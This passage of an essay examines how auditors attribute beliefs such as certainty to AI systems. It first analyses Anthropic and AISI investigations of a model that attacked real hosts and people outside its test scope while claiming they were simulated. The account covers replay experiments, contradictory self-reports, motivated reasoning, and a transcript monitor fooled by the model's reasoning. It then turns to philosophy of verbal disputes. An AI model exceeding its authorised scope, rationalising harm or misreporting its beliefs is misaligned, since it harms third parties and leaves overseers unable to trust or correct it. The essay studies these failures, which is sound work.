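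The model's answers moved the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when it published the software, at around action 1,400, it was close to zero. The figure then jumped to about 40% after the transcript was condensed for the second time. (When a transcript grows too long, software replaces it with a summary.)

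The claim "Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation" therefore needs to include a time, because it may be true of the hours around publication but false of the moment when the model chose its plan. The jump after the summary also suggests that the contents of the model's input strongly affected its answers, separately from any new evidence about the internet. Anthropic warns that the wording of a follow-up question affects the answer too. A general question such as "What's going on?" often gets a different response from a pointed one about whether the model is online.

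### What changed the model's words and what changed its actions

If Mythos 5 was willing to attack only because it believed the targets were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling from two points in the transcript after adding details that made the connection look more real or more fake. Just before the model committed to its plan, signs that the connection was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs whichever details were added. The details also made no clear difference to what it did from the earlier point.

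One of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions is that a belief must guide what a system does, and the model's statements about the simulation meet this condition poorly here. But a model that writes "this might be real" may still think it very unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show that its credence rose to anything like 88%.

A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the software by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it searched for a simulated place to upload it instead. So its behavior depended somewhat on whether its targets were real, though it seems to have needed something close to proof that they were.

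Anthropic also suspected that the model kept going largely because it had already been going. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the model's input, the model stopped in 90% of runs. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Nothing about the internet had changed in those three turns, so it is hard to attribute the difference to a change in the evidence.

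Anthropic names two weaknesses in these experiments. Edited text and simulated replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and each replay starts from a transcript that already contains harmful actions, which the model may simply continue. Because AI graders classified most of the outputs, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate. A badly adjusted grader should distort both conditions similarly.

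### Answers that contradicted each other

Anthropic once asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Anthropic then pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less, though it had received no new evidence. In other cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of real harm, it was also asked why it was continuing. Across all such cases, it retracted the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated 56% of the time, and it stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

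Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This is slightly too strong, because the challenge may have changed the model's mind. Smolin and Wilder found that the same model can reach different beliefs when it reasons about the same case again. But if the model changed its mind without evidence, and its new belief permitted what it was already doing, that is what one would expect from rationalisation.

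Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% for an ordinary question. This is the most direct sign that it held something back, but Anthropic describes the effect as not large and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Weak evidence from activations

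Two interpretability tools gave consistent results. A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of plain English, gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. A template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. Words of doubt such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

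Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the lens scores only single words. The autoencoder also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers as rationalisation, but Anthropic says this may be innocent. In those answers the model was arguing that the environment was simulated, so "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

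Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the same assessment withdraws a claim for relying on what the model said. Familiarity helps researchers read a statement correctly, but the statement may still be insincere. The resampling results seem more informative about what Mythos 5 believed, because they show whether its statements had any connection with its conduct.

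### The readings that survive

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, after reading the evidence in a biased way. This would explain why its doubts faded as it became more committed to the plan, and why Anthropic did not find that it was aware of being dishonest. It doesn't explain why the model attacked just as often after it wrote that the target might be real.

Indifference explains that result better. In five places, the model responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, although Anthropic stresses that it wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them. The model also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent. Since it stopped when told outright that it was real, it was indifferent at most to possible or probable harm.

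The model's statements may also have been insincere. The private notes, the contradictory answers and the activations all provide some support for this, but each has another explanation. To call the statements lies, an auditor would have to show that the model didn't believe them, and none of the evidence shows that.

These readings can be combined. A model might start with real doubts, go ahead without caring much about them, and end up convinced by its own repeated statements. Anthropic accuses the models of biased reasoning and recklessness, and both charges hold in any of these cases. Biased reasoning can produce a sincere belief. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a street she thinks is probably empty is reckless even if the street is empty. Likewise, Anthropic could judge Mythos 5 severely without saying that the model knew its targets were real.

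The other models in Anthropic's incidents are easier to describe. One of them, an internal research model, used about 50,000 tokens to consider whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. It also read the evidence with a bias, but its conclusion did govern its conduct. It backed off in every run when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never backed off when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated. "It believed it was in a simulation" is therefore better supported for this model than for Mythos 5, even though both wrote much the same thing.

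Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. When asked, it said that its target was a real company 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real did not change how often it engaged the target, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful note cut it to zero. The belief wasn't very robust, since the model always conceded that it lacked permission when asked who had granted it. It still passed the test that Mythos 5's professed belief failed, because changing the belief changed what the model did.

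### AISI's account of its own incident

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected the activity on July 28 and published its report on August 4, so it had about as little time as Anthropic. AISI nevertheless declined to say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, because its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports one reason this was difficult to judge, which is that the model wrote that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real, yet apparently treated the developers on it as part of the scenario. An auditor who correctly said that the model believed the website was real could therefore still be wrong to say that it believed the developers were.

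AISI was less careful elsewhere in the same report. It wrote that a faulty prompt in some runs had left the agent believing, incorrectly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI didn't hedge this claim or describe any test of it. The claim may well be true, since the prompt gave the agent a reason for that belief, but Anthropic's July claim had the same kind of support from a misleading prompt.

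AISI also described the agent's conduct as deception, which on the standard philosophical view must be intentional. If the agent thought the maintainer was a fictional character, it is unclear whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Some researchers prefer a behavioural definition, which would avoid this problem, but AISI did not say which definition it was using.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) repeated AISI's uncertainty about what the model had understood. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI went further in The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, describing Mythos 5 as apparently aware that its target was a real person. He took this as a sign that Anthropic controls its models less well than it thinks. Anthropic was more cautious and, according to Engadget's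 *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, was working with AISI to find out more about what the model had understood.

### The October reports

On October 23, both organisations published further analyses of AISI's incident. AISI's analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, used replays. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

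These edits did not lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked, the model often agreed that attacking would do harm, but it still attacked when they let it continue. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never wrongly concluded that a target was real. A careless but unbiased model would sometimes make each mistake. AISI called the pattern motivated reasoning, but cautioned that chains of thought alone can't establish what drove the model's actions. Establishing that would take further experiments and more information about its training.

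In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The scenario alone therefore doesn't explain what it did. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is a more serious charge than motivated reasoning, because dishonesty is usually deliberate and people often don't notice the bias in their own reasoning.

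One AISI result seems to conflict with Anthropic's September findings. In Anthropic's incident, an outright statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5's original route, but in AISI's, a clear statement that the target was a real person made no difference. This may be due to the tasks or to where the statement appeared. Anthropic put it in the output the model had just received, while AISI put it in a summary. Position could matter a good deal, since reminders about scope lost much of their effect within three turns, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

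### How the standards differed

The table compares five of these descriptions by the evidence behind them and by what they imply about blame.

| Description | Evidence accepted | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July: Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated | The prompt and the model's own statements | Excuses the model and points to the test set-up |
| AISI, August: it was unclear how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test | Early analysis with mixed results | Leaves the question open |
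| AISI, August: in some runs the agent believed the task had no permitted solution | A faulty prompt | Partly excuses the agent and points to AISI's own test |
| Anthropic, September: the professed belief came from biased reasoning and was perhaps not genuine | Statements, replays, follow-up questions and activations | Makes the model's conduct look worse, without saying that it knew |
| AISI, October: the model engaged in motivated reasoning | Edited replays and separate questions about harm | Makes its conduct look worse, but leaves the cause open |

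In July, Anthropic accepted a model's statement about its situation unless something clearly contradicted it, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted that Mythos 5 was sincere. This standard was too low. The result for Mythos 5 suited Anthropic, since a misconfigured test is less damaging to a developer than a badly behaved model. But Anthropic applied the same standard when the result was damaging. It wrote that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and carried on, again using the model's written reasoning as evidence.

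In August, AISI put the burden of proof on anyone claiming either that the agent believed it was in a test or that it understood its actions were real. This was the better rule for a question on which so much blame depended. But AISI didn't apply it to every belief, as its unhedged remark about the missing solution shows. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because the remark drew attention to a fault in AISI's own test. More probably, nobody thought of it as a claim that needed evidence.

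Anthropic corrected its own claim, published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and by October was using harsher language than AISI, so the case was not simply one of a lax developer and a strict auditor. But Anthropic did not completely abandon its earlier habit. The September assessment also covers new simulated tests in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Anthropic wrote that in all the harmful runs the model involved believed the situation was fake in some way, and its evidence was again the chain of thought, though it added that it suspected biased reasoning and hadn't repeated its fuller analysis for these runs.

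Accepting a model's account of what it believes can also weaken safety systems. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor is an AI system that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for dangerous conduct. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

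### METR and confidence in a model

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and developers' claims about them, independently investigate its incidents. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

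METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence in one report was generally clear and that more analysis would help in some places. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. A reviewer can criticize the argument in this way and still think the conclusion is true.

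The same distinction was central in October. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR replied in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

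Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the rating but disagree about how much confidence the evidence justifies. Their dispute is about people's certainty, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what Mythos 5 had believed. An example with invented numbers shows why the quality of the methods matters so much. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.9 that the risk is low, and a safety assessment gives a reassuring result 98% of the time when it is. If the assessment also gives a reassuring result 10% of the time when the risk is high, that result should raise the credence to about 0.99. If it does so 80% of the time, the credence should rise only to about 0.92. "Low" would be the best guess in both cases, but the probability of high risk would be about seven times as great in the second.

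## Finding out whether a dispute is about facts, words or standards

Anthropic and METR disagreed about how much the evidence showed. Two parties can also accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a system was certain. Suppose the developer of the planning agent reports that the agent was certain that Mill Bridge was closed, because it stated a confidence of 0.95 and gave the same answer in all 20 runs. An auditor refuses to call it certain, because only 88% of the answers it gives at that confidence are correct. Both parties accept all of these figures.

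Repeating these tests would be a waste of money, since neither side expects different results. Their next step depends on what they disagree about. They may only mean different things by "certain", in which case defining the word would end the argument. But they may also disagree about how people ought to use the word, because they disagree about what a dispatcher who reads it ought to do.

### Banning the disputed word

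William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its sides and back, because the squirrel turns as he does. Once people see this, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

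Sometimes one party is wrong about what a word means. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed to be true. One of them says she lied, because he thinks "lie" covers every false statement. He is right about what Sue did but mistaken about the meaning of "lie". People who say that a model "lied" whenever its answer is wrong may be making the same mistake.

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms, and look for a sentence they still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which roughly means that settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to agree about the original sentence too. That agreement mustn't come merely from changing their minds about what the word means. Two astronomers might disagree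 about whether scientific terms should follow tradition, and settling that might settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by settling what "planet" means. If the parties can't find a suitable sentence, their dispute was probably verbal.

In the Mill Bridge case, the parties would have to give up "certain", "sure" and "free of doubt". Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own name. The parties could call the agent "firm" about an answer if it states a confidence of at least 0.95 and keeps repeating the answer, and "accurate" if at least 95% of its answers at that confidence are correct. Both sides agree that the agent was firm but not accurate. If they can find nothing else to disagree about, they can end the dispute by reporting both findings in those words.

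The developer might protest that certainty really is firmness. Chalmers would reply that this is now a question about how people use a word. A linguist could investigate it, but the parties would learn nothing more about the agent from the answer. Chalmers recommends treating belief the same way. Researchers can ask which states do the various things they expect beliefs to do, instead of asking which state is really belief.

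Some arguments about "know" may be verbal too. A sceptic like Unger and a contextualist can agree about which beliefs meet an everyday standard and which meet an extremely strict one, and disagree only about which standard "know" refers to. Any further disagreement must be about something else, such as which standard people have reason to care about.

Before concluding that their dispute is verbal, the developer and the auditor could use the relation between the two kinds of certainty to check whether they still disagree about something. Beddor suggests that a proposition is epistemically certain for someone if and only if she ought to be psychologically certain of it. So the parties can ask whether the agent ought to have been as confident as it was. Given a record of 88%, both should probably say no. They could then agree that the agent was more confident than its record justified, which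 is more informative than either side's claim about whether it was "certain".

### Limits of the test

Chalmers presents the test as a rule of thumb. The replacement sentence may contain another disputed word, and then the parties have to repeat the test. For example, they might disagree about whether the agent's answer was justified. By "justified", one may mean that the agent had good evidence in its input, and the other that its method usually gives correct answers. They would need to ban that word as well and see what disagreement remained.

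The result also applies only to the people who take part. This developer and this auditor might disagree about the meaning of a word in a sentence that two other people dispute on the facts. People can also accept the same sentence while meaning different things by it. If two auditors both sign a statement that the agent was certain, one may mean that it was firm and the other that it was accurate. Nobody will notice, because there is no dispute to investigate. The test is therefore worth trying on sentences that everyone accepts, particularly in a report with several authors.

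A count of factual disagreements can include disagreements about what a word means. Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, had nine language models check 250 statements from a database against passages from Wikipedia. The models rejected statements that the database treated as true 554 times. Another model read their explanations and classified 219 of these rejections, about 40%, as disagreements about the meaning of a word. For example, one model rejected the statement that chocolate is made from sugar, with the explanation that sugar is added to it and isn't a primary ingredient. The models date from 2024 and no person checked the classifications, so the 40% is only a rough guide.

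The auditor's 88% could have the same problem. If roadworks close one lane of a bridge and the agent says the bridge is closed, whether the agent is wrong depends on what "closed" means. Suppose 6 of the 12 wrong answers in every hundred are of this kind. Under a looser definition of "closed", the agent would be right 94% of the time, so the 88% that both sides accepted would depend on the definition.

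A deeper limit is that some concepts may be too basic to replace. Suppose two people agree about everything mice do and everything that happens in their brains, but disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they can't use "conscious", "experience" or any similar word, they may have no way to express their disagreement, yet it still seems to be about mice. Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock. His candidates include consciousness and the moral "ought", and he notes that some philosophers would add "know". Someone who agrees with Williamson that knowledge has no analysis might well add it.

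If the developer means that the agent feels no doubt, "certain" could perhaps be bedrock, because a feeling may be impossible to describe in other terms. But a developer who supports the claim of certainty with a stated probability and 20 repeated answers doesn't seem to mean that. Chalmers thinks people can only rarely defend a claim to have reached bedrock, and admits that he has no foolproof way to check one. It seems fair to ask anyone who claims to have reached bedrock what evidence would count for or against the extra fact, because an audit can't settle the matter if there is none.

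### One meaning with different priorities

The philosopher Michael Slote explained such disputes differently in *The theory of important criteria* (1966), and soon applied his explanation to certainty. Philosophers often treat certainty as an absolute, while ordinary people usually don't. On Slote's theory, both groups use "certain" in the same ordinary sense, which involves several criteria, but they disagree about how important one of those criteria is. That criterion is probably that error must be impossible.

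Slote denied that "certain" is ambiguous or vague in a way that would explain the difference. He thought the disagreement about importance explained it. His view is attractive. If the word were ambiguous, a philosopher who says it isn't certain that the sun will rise and a commuter who says it is would be like two people talking about a river bank and a savings bank, and neither would have any reason to give way. Vagueness produces doubtful cases at the edge of a word's use, such as a man who is nearly bald. But the philosopher rejects even the clearest everyday examples of certainty, so drawing a sharper boundary wouldn't satisfy him.

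Slote sided with the philosophers. He argued that there is reason to think certainty is some sort of absolute, and therefore that no empirical statement (one that depends on observation) is certain. He also rejected the view, which he attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Wisdom, that the problem is a confusion. Unger reached a similar conclusion, but his argument concerns people's states of mind rather than statements.

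On this theory, the developer and the auditor use "certain" in the same sense. Confidence, consistency and accuracy are all relevant to it, but the auditor gives accuracy more weight. Each side therefore needs to explain why its favoured criterion matters, rather than just define the word. The auditor can say that dispatchers will use the word to decide whether to check a closure. The developer can say that the agent's confidence explains why it sent the van the long way round. If Slote's own conclusion is right, though, neither should call the closure certain, even if 99.9% of such answers were correct.

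Both reasons are good, but they serve different purposes, which points to a weakness in Slote's theory. It is hard to see how a criterion could be important without being important for some purpose. Once the parties name the purpose, they can usually state their disagreement without the word "certain", so Chalmers's test will detect it. Slote's theory is still a useful warning against assuming that two people who apply a word differently must define it differently.

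### Using a word to argue about its use

Oscar and Callie are making chilli. Oscar tastes it and says it's spicy. Callie says it isn't spicy at all, though they agree about how it tastes. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that the cooks are negotiating how to use "spicy" for a practical reason, which is that Callie will find it harder to add more chilli powder once everyone in the kitchen accepts that the chilli is spicy. In a metalinguistic negotiation like this, people use a word in conflicting ways to press their views about how it should be used.

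In a debate about whether waterboarding is torture, one speaker may use the United Nations definition, which includes severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or to obtain information. Another may use a definition the US Justice Department once followed, which required pain on the level of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of an important bodily function. Both may be right by their own definitions, and they may agree about what waterboarding does to a prisoner. But interrogators and courts will treat prisoners differently depending on which definition they adopt, so it would be absurd to tell the speakers that they are only arguing about a word.

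A negotiation over how to use a word can also have a better and a worse answer. A botanist says a tomato is a fruit, and a chef says it isn't. Plunkett and Sundell think the botanist's usage is objectively better suited to a biology class, because it groups things that belong together in nature. The chef's usage has advantages in a kitchen.

Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, separate disputes about how people use a word from disputes about how they should use it. Suppose the developer says dispatchers take "certain" to describe the agent's state, and the auditor says dispatchers take it as a promise of accuracy. They could settle this by showing the report to a hundred dispatchers and asking what they understood. If the developer and auditor are really arguing about how the word should be used in safety reports, the survey would be useful evidence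 but couldn't settle the dispute by itself.

Plunkett and Sundell also point out that people may disagree about where on a scale a word begins to apply, or about which scale the word belongs to. Someone could argue, for example, that "rich" ought to measure emotional fulfilment instead of money. In the Mill Bridge dispute, the developer is measuring the agent's confidence and the auditor is measuring its accuracy. The dispute can look like one about a threshold, because they would agree about this case if the auditor lowered the threshold to 85%. But suppose the agent states a confidence of only 0.60 in answers about motorways, and 99% of them are correct. The auditor would have to call the agent certain, and the developer would refuse. They need to choose a scale, or use a different word for each, before they discuss a threshold.

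Many people would reject this description of what they are doing. The auditor may insist, "I'm talking about the agent, not about the word 'certain'." Plunkett and Sundell (2021), in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*, respond to the objection that their view attributes unacceptable false beliefs to ordinary speakers. They had already argued in 2013 that people can tell that they disagree and that it matters without having reliable views about how their words convey the disagreement. Even linguists dispute which parts of a message belong to a sentence's literal meaning.

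People may also argue about a word because of a practical question. Plunkett and Sundell compare such disputes to that of a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Similarly, the auditor may argue about "certain" because she thinks dispatchers should check the agent's answers. *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, a reply to the philosopher Herman Cappelen, adds that speakers in these disputes can also disagree about matters unrelated to language, and often care more about those. The auditor's protest is therefore partly right, since her concern is the agent and its users.

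A harder version of the objection is that speakers usually think they mean the same thing by the word. If they are negotiating between two meanings, each has misunderstood the other, and a sensible interpreter tries not to attribute mistakes like that without good reason. When people in a kitchen argue about whether a dish is spicy, there is little evidence of whether they mean the same thing. In an audit, the parties can write down what they mean and compare their definitions before anyone has to interpret them.

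Asking the parties to give up the disputed word won't always show what the dispute is about, however. Someone who understands that the two sides define the word differently may still refuse to let the other side have it, because the word influences people. For example, "Our agent is firm about road closures" would sound odd in a brochure and wouldn't persuade dispatchers to stop checking, as "certain" might. Refusing a substitute for "certain" is therefore not evidence of a disagreement about the agent.

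Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. The Mill Bridge case gives this some support. The developer and the auditor could disagree about whether dispatchers should check closures without either having used the word "certain". They could also agree on a definition and still disagree about the checks. Negotiating over the word is one way to pursue that disagreement, but getting a definition accepted doesn't establish who is right about the checks.

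### Disagreement between people with different standards

Contextualists have trouble explaining why the developer and the auditor disagree. If each means "certain by my standard", both can be right, just as two people on the phone can both be right when one in Leeds says "It's raining here" and the other in Lisbon says "It isn't raining here". Neither caller would begin with "No". Yet the auditor does say "No, it wasn't certain", and this seems a sensible reply.

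Lewis compares a conversation to a game with a shared score, which includes the current standard. Two people in the same conversation can therefore disagree about what that standard is. But developers and auditors often write separate reports, months apart and for different readers, so it is hard to say what score they would share.

Contextualists can also use a point from Plunkett and Sundell, who show that two people may disagree even if their sentences are literally compatible. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies, "No, it has two." On a common analysis, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker conveyed that there is only one, which is false. Similarly, the developer and the auditor may each say something true about the agent while conveying incompatible views about which standard to use.

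This account also applies to people who have never spoken to each other. For Plunkett and Sundell, a disagreement is a conflict between what two people accept, whether or not they express it. The developer and the auditor could therefore have disagreed about what standard should guide dispatchers before either had read anything the other wrote. But on this account the auditor's "No" is about the standard, although she thought it was about the agent, so contextualists who accept it still face the objection about speakers' mistakes.

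The philosopher John MacFarlane tries to show that the developer and the auditor still disagree, and that their disagreement isn't about standards or words. On his relativist view, the developer asserts that the agent was certain, and the auditor denies that same proposition. Whether it is true depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it, not the standard of whoever asserted it. The developer's claim is true when assessed by the developer's standard and false when assessed by the auditor's. No single standard makes both of them right, so they disagree in a way that the callers in Leeds and Lisbon do not.

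The two views also differ when someone's standard changes. If the developer adopts the auditor's standard a year later, then on Lewis's account it can stand by its old report, which was true when it appeared. On MacFarlane's account, the developer must now judge the old claim false and retract it, although it did nothing wrong in making it. MacFarlane's account is closer to how people normally behave. A company would sound evasive if it insisted that its report had been true because its standards were lower then.

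But under relativism, each side is right by its own standard, and the theory gives neither side a reason to adopt the other's. This is awkward for published reports, which many people assess. A courier firm could correctly call the developer's sentence true while an ambulance service correctly called it false. MacFarlane explains better than the contextualist why the parties contradict each other, but to settle the dispute they would still have to argue about which standard to use.

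### When the facts are in dispute too

Now suppose the company wants to use the agent during floods, which it has never been tested on. The developer expects 88% of its confident answers to be correct there too, and the auditor expects about 70%. The developer says it would stop calling the agent certain if the figure fell below 80%, while the auditor would still require 95%.

A test can settle the factual part of this dispute. The parties could collect 100 independent questions about flood closures on which the agent states a confidence of at least 0.95, and agree beforehand that 80 or more correct answers will count in the developer's favour. If one of their two predictions is right, this rule will pick the wrong one less than 2% of the time. They should also agree beforehand what counts as a closed bridge, since a flooded road may be open to lorries but closed to cars.

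A result near 70% would end the argument, because neither side would call the agent certain about floods, while a result near 88% would leave them with the original dispute. Chalmers calls such disputes partly verbal. It helps to ask each side before the test what result would change its mind. If the developer had said that none would, because it uses "certain" only for the agent's confidence, the test couldn't have settled whether to use the word, though it might still be worth running for safety.

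Many real disputes are mixed in this way. The dispute about Mythos 5 was partly factual, because researchers had to find out how the model would act if told its targets were real. The disagreement between philosophers and computer scientists over whether language models know anything may have been partly about words.

If the parties are really arguing about what "certain" should allow a dispatcher to do, arithmetic can help. Suppose the agent reports 1,000 closures at this level of confidence, of which 120 are mistaken, and a dispatcher can check each one in two minutes, or all of them in 2,000 minutes. If a needless detour delays a courier by 10 minutes, the mistakes waste 1,200 minutes, and checking isn't worth the time. If it delays a heavy lorry by 40 minutes, they waste 4,800 minutes, and checking is well worth it. The break-even point is a detour of about 17 minutes. Using "certain"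 to mean that no check is needed would therefore suit the courier firm but mislead the haulier.

The calculation leaves out the patient in an ambulance, and it doesn't determine how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. But the parties can now argue about these issues directly, and each can see what evidence the other would need.

The table lists what the parties might find they still disagree about, and what they should do in each case.

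| Remaining disagreement | Diagnosis | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| None | Verbal | Write down both definitions and use a separate word for each |
| How often the agent is right about flood closures | Factual | Run more tests |
| What dispatchers take "certain" to mean | Factual, but about the word | Ask dispatchers |
| Whether dispatchers should act without checking | About the standard | Compare the costs and argue about what the word should license |
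| Something they can't express in other words | Verbal, or possibly bedrock | Report the measurements and leave the question open |

Sometimes the parties have to settle what a word means even if they agree about everything else. Chalmers accepts that disputes about words matter when a law, a contract or a promise depends on them. Suppose the developer's contract requires it to pay compensation for every wrong answer the agent was "certain" of. Under its own definition, the developer owes compensation for 120 of the 1,000 answers. It may therefore prefer the auditor's definition, under which it owes nothing because the agent wasn't certain of any of them.

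The parties may also disagree about what kind of dispute they are having, a possibility that *Contested metalinguistic negotiation* (2023) examines. The developer may say the dispute is only about a word, while the auditor says it is about safety. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is only verbal, the right thing to do is declare it over. Calling the dispute verbal is therefore convenient for whichever side has already published its choice of word. If the developer has published "certain" and the auditor agrees to drop the matter, dispatchers will keep reading "certain" and some will stop checking.

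## Wording an attribution so that readers can check it

A dispatcher may stop checking after reading the word "certain", so auditors need to take as much care over the wording as over the tests. To let readers check an attribution, the author has to identify the system, including its version and the time, and give the proposition as a full sentence. The author also has to report the measure or test and its result, and state the standard and the reason for choosing that standard. The attribution should also include what finding would make the author withdraw it.

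Authors can easily forget to state what evidence would make them withdraw an attribution. In July, for example, Anthropic could have written that it would withdraw its claim about Mythos 5's belief if signs of a real target didn't change how often the model attacked. Readers can't use a promise to reconsider "if new evidence emerges", because they don't know what evidence to look for.

### Three sentences from an incident report

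Suppose the delivery company's planning agent sends a 20-tonne lorry over Mill Bridge, which has a 7.5-tonne limit, and the lorry cracks the deck. The company writes in its report that the AI "was certain about the route", "believed it was a drill" and "knew about the weight limit".

"Certain about the route" contains no proposition. Readers will probably think the agent was sure that the route was safe, but the logs show only how sure it was about the distance. Auditors could write this instead:

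> When version 3.2 of the planning agent issued its route on 4 March, it was certain that the route over Mill Bridge was the shortest, meaning that it showed almost no doubt. It stated a confidence of 0.99 and gave the same answer in 98 of 100 reruns. To use that word, the auditors required a confidence of at least 0.99 and at least 95 matching reruns, because the company sends out routes at that level without a human check. They would withdraw "certain" if rewording the question often changed the answer.

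The company's only evidence for "believed it was a drill" was a line in the agent's chain of thought. The auditors would need to test whether this belief had affected the route:

> The instance that planned the route probably believed the order was part of a drill, and it wrote this at the time. The agent sent the lorry over the bridge in 46 of 50 reruns, but in only 4 of 50 when the auditors added a line saying the order was real. Adding a line about the weather made no difference. The auditors required this kind of evidence because the belief would partly excuse the agent. They would withdraw the claim if the agent often sent overweight lorries over bridges on orders it described as real.

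"Knew about the weight limit" could mean only that the agent knew there was one. The replacement gives the figure and tests whether the agent got it from a good source:

> The same instance knew that Mill Bridge had a limit of 7.5 tonnes. The council confirms the figure, and the agent had copied it from the council's web page. In reruns with a real order, the agent sent the lorry over the bridge 4 times in 50 when the page was unchanged, and 47 times in 50 when the auditors changed the figure on the page to 40 tonnes. The auditors used "knew" only for a true belief that depended on a reliable source, because the agent might have guessed such a common limit. They would withdraw the word if the page turned out to describe a different Mill Bridge.

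Each replacement is more than ten times as long as the original. A summary can cite the test results instead of including them, but it should keep the proposition and words such as "probably".

### How readers respond to confident wording

People judge an AI system partly by how its answers sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to the participants.

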